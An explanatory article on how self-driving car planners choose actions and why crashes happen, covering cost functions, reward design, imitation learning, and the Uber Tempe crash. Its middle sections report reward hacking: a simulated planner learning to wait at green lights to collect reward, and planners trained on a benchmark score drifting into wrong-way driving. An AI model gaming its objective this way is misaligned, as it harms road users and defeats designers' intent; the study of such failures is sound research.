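# Self-driving car crashes caused by objectives pursued in unanticipated situations, and whether more training data can eliminate them

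## How does a self-driving car decide what to do?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do all the driving, within stated limits and without a human driver. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system. The usual definitions come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Driving here includes steering, braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

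The most important distinction for crashes is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 and below, the software only supports a driver. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a gap to the car in front while the driver watches the road and brakes if the gap closes. At Level 3 and above, the system does all the driving, though at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is Level 4. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 3,000 vehicles in February 2026 and drove over four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026).

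Human supervision can also hide the software's mistakes, because a driver who brakes in time prevents the crash that would have exposed them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that driverless operation reveals situations that supervision would hide. The point holds, although Waymo has an interest in making it because it competes with firms that start from driver assistance.

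### From sensors to a path

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* on a fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car describes the stages of a driving decision in unusual detail. The car had one lidar on its roof, which timed laser pulses to measure the distance to objects over 100 metres away in every direction. Its eight radars did the same with radio waves and reached 180 metres in a narrow beam, and it also had ten cameras. The software compared the sensor readings with a detailed map of the route to work out the car's position. In 2026, Waymo describes using a map and the same three types of sensor, with lidar detecting the shape of things, cameras reading signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measuring speed and helping in rain, fog and dust.

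Uber's software then detected objects in the readings and classified each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or, if it fit none of these, "other". It tracked each object from one moment to the next to get its heading and speed. To predict where the object would go, the software assigned it a likely goal and worked out several paths it might take. The planning stage compared those paths with the car's own and changed the car's path if it would cross one of them. The control stage turned the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking, and by then new readings had arrived.

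So the planner works only from estimates of what is on the street. Uber's software generally assigned the goal of moving along a traffic lane to any object in that lane labeled "vehicle". It assigned no goal to an object labeled "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. A labeling error earlier in the process could therefore make even a good planner disregard a person completely.

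### What the planner scores

In each cycle a typical planner generates many candidate paths, gives each a number and picks the one with the best number, as *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) describes. The rule that produces the number is the objective. When engineers write it by hand they call it a cost function, and lower is better. A common form is a weighted sum, which in simplified form looks like this:

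$$C(\tau) = w_1\,\text{harm}(\tau) + w_2\,\text{violations}(\tau) + w_3\,\text{discomfort}(\tau) - w_4\,\text{progress}(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a candidate path, and the weights $w$ set the trade-offs, such as how much rough braking a metre of progress can offset.

The research planner in *LookOut* (2021), for example, penalizes a path if the car's outline would overlap another road user's, or if the car would pass others at high speed or follow too closely. The penalty for running a red light is proportional to how far the car intrudes, and the penalty for speeding is proportional to the excess speed. The planner also penalizes hard acceleration, hard braking and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Distance covered along the route reduces the total penalty, since otherwise the plan with the lowest penalty would often be to stay parked.

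Prediction enters through the harm term. Another road user may do several different things, so the planner in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) works out the collision penalty for each predicted path and weights it by that path's probability:

$$\text{harm}(\tau) = \sum_k p_k\,h(\tau, y_k)$$

In this formula, $y_k$ is one path the other road user might take, $p_k$ is its estimated probability, and $h$ is the penalty for hitting or crowding someone on that path. If the software estimates a one in a hundred chance that a pedestrian will step out, the planner counts only a hundredth of the penalty. If the true chance is one in two, the planner's arithmetic is still correct, but the wrong estimate gives the penalty a fiftieth of the weight it should have.

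People usually choose the weights, without any deep theory. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) uses five weights between 0.01 and 20, chosen by trial and error. *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses a collision cost of 1.5, a progress weight of 0.9 and a comfort weight of 0.15. Changing these weights had little effect on the planner's scores on a set of hard test scenes. Removing a whole term lowered the scores more, and removing progress lowered them most. On another test set, with more interaction between vehicles, removing the collision terms had a greater effect, so which terms seem to matter depends on the test scenes. Training on data can also adjust the weights, as in *QuAD* (2024), but people still chose what to weigh.

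Some limits are hard constraints, which rule out a path whatever its score, unlike penalties, which a large enough gain in progress can outweigh. Uber's test system, for example, would not brake harder than 7 metres per second squared on its own. Waymo's cars have a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes it as a backstop for paths that break a limit or risk a collision.

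In many newer planners much of the objective sits in the training. Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded scenes. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe such a model at Waymo. It takes in five seconds of history, in the form of tracked objects, road layout and traffic lights, and predicts the next eleven seconds of movement for the car and the road users around it, one small step at a time. Training minimises a cross-entropy loss:

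$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(A_t \mid A_{<t}, S)$$

$A_t$ stands for the movements that happened at step $t$, $S$ for the scene, and $p_\theta$ for the probability the model assigned to those movements. The loss is low when the model assigned a high probability to what the drivers did. The formula has no term for collisions, so the model learns to avoid them only because the recorded drivers did.

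In reinforcement learning, the model drives, usually in a simulator, receives rewards and penalties for what happens, and shifts towards actions that earn more. Waymo also trains its driving model this way, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), which doesn't give the reward formula. People write these formulas, called reward functions, and the published ones are poor. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran eight simple sanity checks on reward functions from earlier driving research and found near-universal flaws. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists nine publications that leave out comfort and two that penalise hard braking, which can work against safety. The reward functions behind commercial cars may well be better than these research ones, but they are hard to judge when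 nobody outside the company has seen them.

### Separate modules or one network

Uber's 2018 car used a modular system, with separate stages for detection, tracking, prediction and planning, and engineers could read the output of each stage. An end-to-end system uses one network trained to turn sensor data into a path or steering commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in 2025 that Tesla had moved away from modules, although they were easier to debug, because "codifying human values was really difficult". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes him and reports that Wayve, a British start-up, also trains a single model for the entire driving task.

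The companies' systems differ less than their marketing suggests. Waymo's system has three large learned parts, shown in a diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026). A fast encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into representations of objects. A slower vision-language model, which is related to the models behind chatbots and also takes in images, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to make predictions and plan the car's path. During training, error signals run back through all three parts, so Waymo's system is also end-to-end in a sense. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says in the Understanding AI article that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a network trained this way can still have modules.

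Waymo nevertheless rejects the pure version, in which a model turns pixels directly into steering. In August 2026 Waymo called it a black box whose decisions are hard to understand, and presented the independent validation layer as non-negotiable. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", about which little is public. Leading operators thus commonly describe their systems as a few large learned models, but they disagree about how much human-readable structure and separate checking to keep around them.

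### What the training data is

Human driving logs are the oldest kind of training data. Baniodeh and colleagues trained on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers and left out every mile the software had driven. Fleet logs come from the cars in service, and Waymo reports that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. Waymo uses an automated "critic" to find poor driving in those logs, then generates a better alternative for each case and trains on that. Developers use labelled scenes, which are recordings in which people or software have marked what each object is, to train detection and classification.

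The rest of the scenes are simulated. Waymo (2026) describes a generative model that starts from a real event, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way, and continues it with artificial camera and lidar images. In a closed-loop simulation, other traffic reacts when the car brakes or swerves, while in an open-loop replay the traffic moves as it did in the recording, whatever the car does.

All of this improves the car's estimates of what an object is, where it is going and what a competent driver would do next, but it does not determine what counts as a good drive. Imitation makes this distinction less clear because the recordings supply the standard, but people still decided to use imitation and chose which drivers to imitate. Waymo's engineers also built human standards into their critic by tuning it to look at safety, traffic law, smoothness and braking comfort.

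Researchers in this field often discuss two gaps in training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it encounters in use, as when a model trained on dry, sunny streets first drives through wet leaves under a low sun. The long tail is the many situations that are each very rare but not rare as a group, such as a mattress on the motorway, a loose horse or a man carrying a door across the street. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle with a clear lane beside it, where the sensible choice is still to turn round or go another way.

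### When the car cannot go on

Every Level 4 system has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. One of SAE International's examples is a system that drives only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather. Uber's test cars drove only on mapped roads, at no more than 45 miles an hour, and avoided heavy rain and snow.

If the car leaves that domain, or a part fails, the system performs a fallback and brings the car to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A car with a failing computer might put on its hazard lights and park on the hard shoulder. The standard also allows the car to simply stop in its lane, and which is safer depends on the road. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the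 state's new rules, replaced an older definition, "low-risk operating condition", with "stable, stopped". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global UN rules in June 2026. Guidance for those rules uses the more cautious phrase "mitigated risk condition".

Often the car needs only remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere who does not steer. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object that seems too big to drive over, and an assistant looks through its cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells it to proceed. Waymo has about 70 such agents on duty at any time, roughly one for every 43 cars, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that half of the company's agents work in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo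 defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based response team can move a stopped vehicle remotely. Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven operators, argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when nobody is at the wheel than when the car has a human backup.

### Three kinds of fault

Suppose a worker kneels in the lane behind a parked van to pick up a dropped tool. The software might wrongly estimate that he is a bag. Even if the cost function heavily penalizes hitting people, its inputs include no person, so the car drives on.

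The car may also label a person on the ground correctly and predict his movements correctly, yet still squeeze past him at speed because that path scores best. This can happen if the objective has no term for passing close to a person on the ground, or if it gives too much weight to progress. In either case the objective is wrong, because its best-scoring action is not the one its designers would want.

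A fallback is unsuitable when what the car does after its ordinary plan ends is wrong for the situation. For example, a car that detects it cannot continue may stop, as its designers intended, but do so across a tram line.

An investigator can separate a wrong estimate from a wrong objective by asking what the planner would do with a perfect description of the scene. If it would pick a good path, the estimate was at fault, and if it would pick the same bad one, the objective was. For a fallback, the question is whether that stop suited that place. A single crash can involve more than one of these faults. The test is easier to run when the software keeps explicit objects, as Uber's did and Waymo's does, because the investigator can correct the label and replay the plan. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering may contain no such description to correct, and then it can be very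 hard to tell a wrong estimate from a wrong objective.

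## How can pursuing a sensible objective cause a crash?

A planner with a reasonable objective can still cause a crash if it misjudges how likely a collision is. A simple calculation about whether to brake shows how.

Let $F$ be the cost of braking for nothing, $H$ the cost of a collision, and $p$ the estimated probability of a collision if the car drives on. Assume for now that braking always prevents the collision. Driving on then has an expected cost of $pH$. Braking costs $F$ only when there was nothing to avoid, so its expected cost is $(1-p)F$. The car should brake when $pH > (1-p)F$, which rearranges to

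$$p > \frac{F}{F+H}$$

With $F = 1$ and $H = 99$, the threshold is 1%. This seems cautious enough, since the designers would accept 99 needless stops to prevent one collision.

Suppose the car meets something its training barely covered, such as two people carrying a sofa across an unlit road. The model estimates a collision probability of 0.2%, but the true figure is 30%. The car calculates an expected cost of about 0.2 for driving on and about 1 for braking, so it drives on. The true expected costs are 29.7 for driving on and 0.7 for braking. The values of $F$ and $H$ are sound, and with the correct $p$ the same objective would have favoured braking.

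Raising $H$ to 499 would lower the threshold to exactly 0.2%, just low enough to make the car brake for the sofa. But the car would also brake in every harmless scene with an estimate above 0.2%. If the model's other estimates are accurate, a scene it scores at 0.5% is harmless 199 times out of 200, and the car would now brake all 200 times. A larger error would require a larger $H$. If the model had estimated 0.02% for the sofa, $H$ would have to be 4,999.

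### What needless braking costs

The car shouldn't brake at the slightest doubt, because needless braking mostly causes delay and discomfort, and occasionally a collision from behind. Uber designed its 2018 test car to hold back hard braking so that it wouldn't react to false alarms, as the next section describes.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated hard braking by the cars of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. When NHTSA (2024) closed the case, it had data on 7,632 hard-braking events. It counted these by how sharply the car slowed, whether or not the car had good reason to, so some of the braking was presumably right. NHTSA found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, about one for every 760 hard-braking events. Four of the crashes involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist,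 and caused an injury.

Evidence from driver-assistance systems is mixed. NHTSA (2026) investigated "phantom braking" in Teslas for four years, with reports covering about 25,900 cars, and identified no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles an hour over one to three seconds, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. This result is a poor guide to robotaxis, since a car without a driver has nobody to press the accelerator. Honda's automatic emergency braking has a worse record. Carrier Management (2024) reports that NHTSA, in a probe covering about 3 million vehicles, had linked it to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that "may be related". When NHTSA later stepped up a separate probe of two other Honda models, it had 475 reports, with three crashes and eight injuries.

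It is less clear whether self-driving cars get hit from behind unusually often. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* covered test cars between 2014 and 2017 and found that rear-end collisions were about twice as frequent as for conventional cars, and mostly at low speed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used federal reports from 2021 to 2024 to study rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. In these crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while human drivers did both about equally often. The low ratio could mean that driverless cars are good at not running into others, or that they brake in ways that get them hit.

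Jang found no evidence that abrupt braking explains why driverless cars are hit from behind. If it did, driverless cars should be stationary more often than human-driven ones when hit, but 52% of driverless cars were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. This check is indirect, because a car hit while still slowing down does not count as stationary. Still, needless braking seems to do little harm on average but great harm when a motorcyclist is close behind, so a single fixed value of $F$ describes that harm badly.

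### Rewards that give a crash a good score

So far we have assumed that the objective is sensible. In reinforcement learning, someone has to write it as a reward function, and published attempts have a poor record. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 research papers in 2021. Their checks cover whether the reward function ranks two drives as people would, how much crash risk it accepts, whether it has loopholes, and whether it rewards results or just habits that usually go with good driving. They also cover outcomes the reward leaves out or counts twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions.

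The ranking check compares a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that stays parked. Suppose a reward function gives up to 100 points, in proportion to how much of the trip the car completes, and subtracts 10 for a collision. The car that crashes halfway gets 40 points and the parked car gets none. Knox and colleagues could do this calculation for nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the crash a higher score than staying parked.

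Raising the penalty helps less than one might expect. With a penalty of 100 points the crash scores −50, so parking now beats a certain crash. But a car that completes its trip with probability $s$ and otherwise crashes halfway has an expected score of

$$100s - 50(1-s)$$

This is above zero whenever $s$ exceeds one third, so a car that crashed on 60% of its trips would still outscore a parked one. To make parking the better choice at one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about a million points. Knox and colleagues worked out the break-even crash rate for all nine functions and compared it with human drivers. Even under the strictest function, driving would outscore parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine came from a racing game, so it shouldn't be held to road standards.

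These penalties are low because a model crashes constantly at the start of training, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a model that already drives passably, or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also used reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. These added rewards tend to fail in unplanned situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. All eight research teams that explained their process had adjusted the reward by hand until the trained car drove well enough. The resulting reward suits the situations in which the researchers watched the car, but nobody knows how well it works in others. By 2024, *A Review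 of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* had found no comprehensive method for validating a driving reward beyond these manual checks, which are hard to apply to anything as complex as traffic.

Later work shows a trained car exploiting such a reward. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) retrained Roach, a popular research planner, in the CARLA driving simulator. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading. The car sometimes learned to wait at green lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA are red most of the time, so a car that waited through the short green phase soon earned the full speed reward again. In many training runs the car eventually stopped doing this, but the finished planner still slowed down as it approached green lights.

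Researchers call this reward hacking, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring rule is flawed from cases where the model exploits a bug in its training environment. Waiting at a green light is a flawed scoring rule, and the usual cure is to change what earns reward. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the whole sum with

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route the car completes in that step. The factors $p_t$ are 1 when the car behaves and lower when it speeds or breaks another soft rule. A collision ends the run, so the car can earn nothing more, and $T$ is a small extra penalty. A stationary car now earns nothing.

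The new, simple reward also let the planner benefit from more driving experience. When Jaeger and colleagues used four times as much driving for each training update, the planner's driving score rose from 21 to 38, and with 300 million samples of driving it reached 64. With Roach's reward, the same fourfold increase led to a planner that stayed still on many routes, and its score fell from 34 to 2. However, if a full route is worth 100 points under the simple reward, as the paper's description implies, a drive that crashes halfway earns about 49 points, while staying parked earns none. The simple reward would therefore fail the ranking check of Knox and colleagues, even though the best possible drive under it has no crashes. This matters when the car can't manage the best possible drive.

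Many researchers still use weighted sums. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes them as typical, but warns that too many terms can send conflicting signals. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a parked car would also receive. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) favour ranking the objectives instead, so that more progress cannot make up for less safety. But strictly ranking safety first is equivalent to making $H$ infinite, which lowers the braking threshold to zero. To make the ranking usable, someone still has to choose a number for how much risk counts as safe enough.

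Developers now also train planners directly on benchmark scores. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, studied a widely used score that covers collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort, but gives no weight to driving in the right direction. They built 42 pairs of plans that differed in direction but matched on everything else. The wrong-way plans travelled almost nine metres against the lane's direction on average, yet their scores differed from those of the right-way plans by only about 0.00002.

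They then compared planners before and after reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive-2B, a planner trained on this score, improved from 0.863 to 0.905, but its lane keeping fell from 0.860 to 0.802 and its compliance with driving direction from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both the score and most of the other measures, perhaps because its much lower starting score left more room to improve. These are modest changes in short simulated tests, and none of them is a crash. A newer version of the benchmark does count driving direction.

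*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar gap in a benchmark that compares a model's planned path with paths rated by people. The standard score checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so a model can score well even if the car moves strangely in between. For training, the paper uses a version that checks the position every second from one to five seconds. Like most such repairs, this one closes a gap that someone had already noticed.

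### Copying the wrong thing

Imitation learning trains a model to copy recordings of human driving, which avoids writing a reward, but the recordings show what drivers did and not why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule matches the recordings almost perfectly but is useless on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

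Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian for three seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second. The brake indicator light is already on in 29 of the 30 frames, so a model that copies the light is right 29 times. It is wrong in the first frame, the only one in which the driver had to notice the pedestrian. Recording twice as many drivers doubles both kinds of frame, so the light remains an almost perfect predictor of braking. A large enough model with enough data may still learn from that first frame, but doing so reduces its training error very little.

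De Haan and colleagues tested this on simple control tasks and video games by showing the model its own previous action. The model then either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as it did without that information, or never matched that performance. In Pong, it predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings more accurately but played worse.

The car's recent movement can act like the dashboard light, because a car that is slowing down now was usually slowing down a moment ago. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving models in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past path as an input. The model with the history predicted the recorded driving better, but it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the model without it. The collision figures varied a lot between runs, so the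 other measures are better evidence. Waymo's imitation model takes in five seconds of history, so it could have the same fault, although this doesn't show that it does.

An intervention, such as switching the light on by hand and seeing whether the driver brakes, settles the matter. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to drive with many different subsets of its inputs. To find the right subset, they either asked an expert about the situations where the versions disagreed or let the versions drive and compared the rewards they earned. This required far fewer questions to the expert than earlier methods did. But letting the versions drive requires a reward function, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

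Later methods try to avoid the questions and the test drives. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the original remedy had worked only in simplified settings with an artificial false clue. Its own method targets one common false clue, the previous action, and learns from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) change the state in which each run starts and use the results to work out which inputs to hide. They prove that under certain assumptions this never hides an input the expert used, but they demonstrate it on balancing a pole and moving a simple robot arm, which are much simpler tasks than city driving.

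Imitation has another weakness, compounding error, which affects even a model that has learned the right causes. A small steering mistake puts the car slightly off the path a human would have taken. The recordings contain few examples of driving from there, so the next mistake is more likely and takes the car further away. Suppose a model makes one mistake in every 1,000 steps in situations like those in the recordings and, as a worst case, gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It makes 0.1 mistakes on average over 100 steps of recorded driving, where each step starts from the human's position, but about 4.9 if it drives those 100 steps itself.

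More data can help a lot with this if it shows recoveries from mistakes. In DAgger, the half-trained model drives, an expert labels each state it reached with what they would have done there, and those labels are added to the training data. De Haan and colleagues note that nobody can put a human driver into every dangerous position a half-trained model might reach, which is why much of this training happens in simulators. Jaeger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that planners trained by imitation still did worse than rule-based or hybrid ones, and that a common explanation is that learning from recordings differs from driving.

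### Avoiding one hazard and causing another

The braking rule assumed that braking can only help. With a motorcyclist close behind, it can also cause a collision. Let $q$ be the probability that braking leads to a rear-end crash and $R$ the cost of that crash. The car should then brake only when

$$pH > (1-p)F + qR$$

If $F = 1$ and $H = 99$ as before, and $q = 5\%$ and $R = 50$, the threshold rises from 1% to 3.5%. A planner without the extra term would brake at an estimated 2% risk ahead, even though driving on has the lower expected cost. A planner that has the term but underestimates $q$ would make the same mistake.

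NHTSA (2022) opened its investigation of Cruise with three reports of cars that had braked hard in response to another road user approaching quickly from behind. In each case, that road user then hit the back of the car. Braking is a bad response to a threat from behind because it closes the gap faster.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar problem. NHTSA (2025) found that hard braking by its cars contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users and three causing injuries. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), a car might brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) adds that in the cyclist case the light had just turned green for the Zoox car, when a driver or rider behind would expect it to pull away.

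Swerving can cause a crash in the same way, but with traffic in the next lane instead of the motorcyclist. Stopping and staying put can too. NHTSA also examined Cruise cars that had done this, and concluded that the danger depends heavily on where the car is and how visible it is. None of the cases it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. In Cruise's worst crash, which the next section covers, the car stopped but then moved again to pull over, with a pedestrian underneath it.

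### Are these really perception failures?

Replaying a crash with a correct description of the scene, as described earlier, shows whether the car crashed only because it failed to identify something nearby or predict its movement. Many of these crashes look like that kind of failure. If so, the remedy is better perception and prediction, and the objective is not the problem.

The objection is right about the people with the sofa, because the car would brake if its estimate were corrected from 0.2% to 30%. The objection also fits much of the public record on needless braking. Many of the Tesla complaints came from sunny roads with shadows, and some of the data matched Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Cruise's recall listed wrong predictions of what road users following closely would do, less precise sensing at short range, and mistaken reactions to a risk ahead. These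 are mainly faults in the estimates, although predicting a motorcyclist's path is a different task from seeing the motorcyclist.

Better perception would not help the car waiting at the green light, because Jaeger and colleagues had already given its planner the simulator's exact record of the scene. Nor would it help the model that copies the dashboard light, which would still drive on with a perfect view of both the pedestrian and the dashboard. The clearest cases of this kind come from research, but commercial cars have crashed this way too. In 2024, a Waymo car hit a utility pole after its software had given the pole too low a damage score.

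According to Zoox's recall report, the software "may have reacted over-cautiously" in some circumstances, which suggests that it gave too much weight to a risk it had estimated correctly. In others it "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision", which is a prediction error. NHTSA's summaries don't specify which kind of fault caused each of Zoox's four collisions or Cruise's ten crashes. Perception and prediction errors probably account for more of the known braking crashes than bad objectives do, but these records aren't detailed enough to show how many more.

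Even when the estimate is at fault, changing the objective could help as well as improving perception. The braking rule treats an estimate of 0.2% the same way whether the model has seen thousands of similar scenes or none. A planner could instead slow the car whenever a scene is unfamiliar, which would give the sensors more time and make any impact less severe. This might have saved the people with the sofa even if the model never learned to recognise them. The car would also slow down for many harmless oddities, so the designers would again have to decide how much needless braking to accept.

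## What went wrong in the Uber and Cruise pedestrian crashes?

Most robotaxi crashes leave too little public evidence to tell whether the car made a wrong estimate or pursued a wrong objective. Two crashes are exceptions, because investigators obtained the cars' logs and published timings to a fraction of a second. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a woman and then dragged her along the street.

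### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The woman, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue at about ten at night. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, but it had no crosswalk at that point. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Over the next few seconds, the software labelled her and predicted her path as follows:

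| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
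| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the goal that went with its label and from its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already seen it. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded this history and treated the woman as a new, stationary object. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that she would follow the lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction therefore placed her outside the car's path.

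Uber's software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her a goal, such as crossing the road, because she was not at a crosswalk. It could still have used her speed to predict that she would cross, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The NTSB faulted the system's design for making no allowance for jaywalking.

The car had plenty of room to stop if the software had predicted the crossing. Uber limited its braking to $a = 7$ metres per second squared and its jerk to $j = 5$ metres per second cubed, so full braking took $t_r = a/j = 1.4$ seconds to build up. At speed $v$, the stopping distance within both limits is

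$$d = v t_r - \tfrac{1}{6} j t_r^3 + \frac{(v - \tfrac{1}{2} j t_r^2)^2}{2a}$$

At 44.6 mph (19.9 metres per second), the car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. By this rough calculation, which ignores any delay in the brakes, it could still have stopped in time until a little over two seconds before impact.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the woman as an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned a path to the right of her, the direction she was walking. At 1.2 seconds, it classified her as a bicycle moving into the lane, and the planned path no longer worked.

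### The one-second wait

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where preventing a collision would take more braking or jerk than its limits allowed. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, although the car did not alert her. Uber told the NTSB that it added the wait because it feared false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

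After that second, the car braked if braking within the limits could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. By definition, an emergency was a situation where braking within the limits could not prevent a collision. Waiting could therefore help only if the hazard moved away or turned out not to exist, and it generally made real emergencies worse.

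In Tempe, the wait ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car sounded its alert. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The jerk limit probably added more to the impact speed than the wait did. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the wait began. If it had started braking immediately within its limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the braking would have built up so slowly. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph by the same calculation. Both speeds are rough estimates that ignore brake delay, and the second assumes that Uber kept its deceleration cap of 7 metres per second squared.

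The Volvo that Uber had converted also came with Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. Uber set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before the car would have hit her and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

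### The operator

Uber relied mainly on the operator in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down at the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. In a later test at the same spot, a police officer driving the car could see a person in similar dark clothes from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down.

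The NTSB therefore gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and too little protection against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one a few months before the crash. The NTSB also listed as factors the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk after taking drugs that can impair judgment, and Arizona's inadequate supervision of such tests.

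This verdict is reasonable for a supervised test car. But it doesn't excuse the software, because a driverless car with the same design would have had nobody to brake during the one-second wait.

### What would have prevented the Tempe crash?

If the planner had received a correct description of the scene from the first detection, it would have had over 100 metres in which to slow the car for the woman walking across its path. The NTSB's account of the software describes no fault in how the planner weighed collisions against progress, so the main fault was a wrong estimate of the scene. Much of the error came from rules that Uber's engineers had written, such as discarding an object's history when its label changed.

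More driving would have done little to correct those rules. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving. Uber also trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. So the company knew about jaywalkers and very probably had many recordings of them, but its prediction rules did not account for them.

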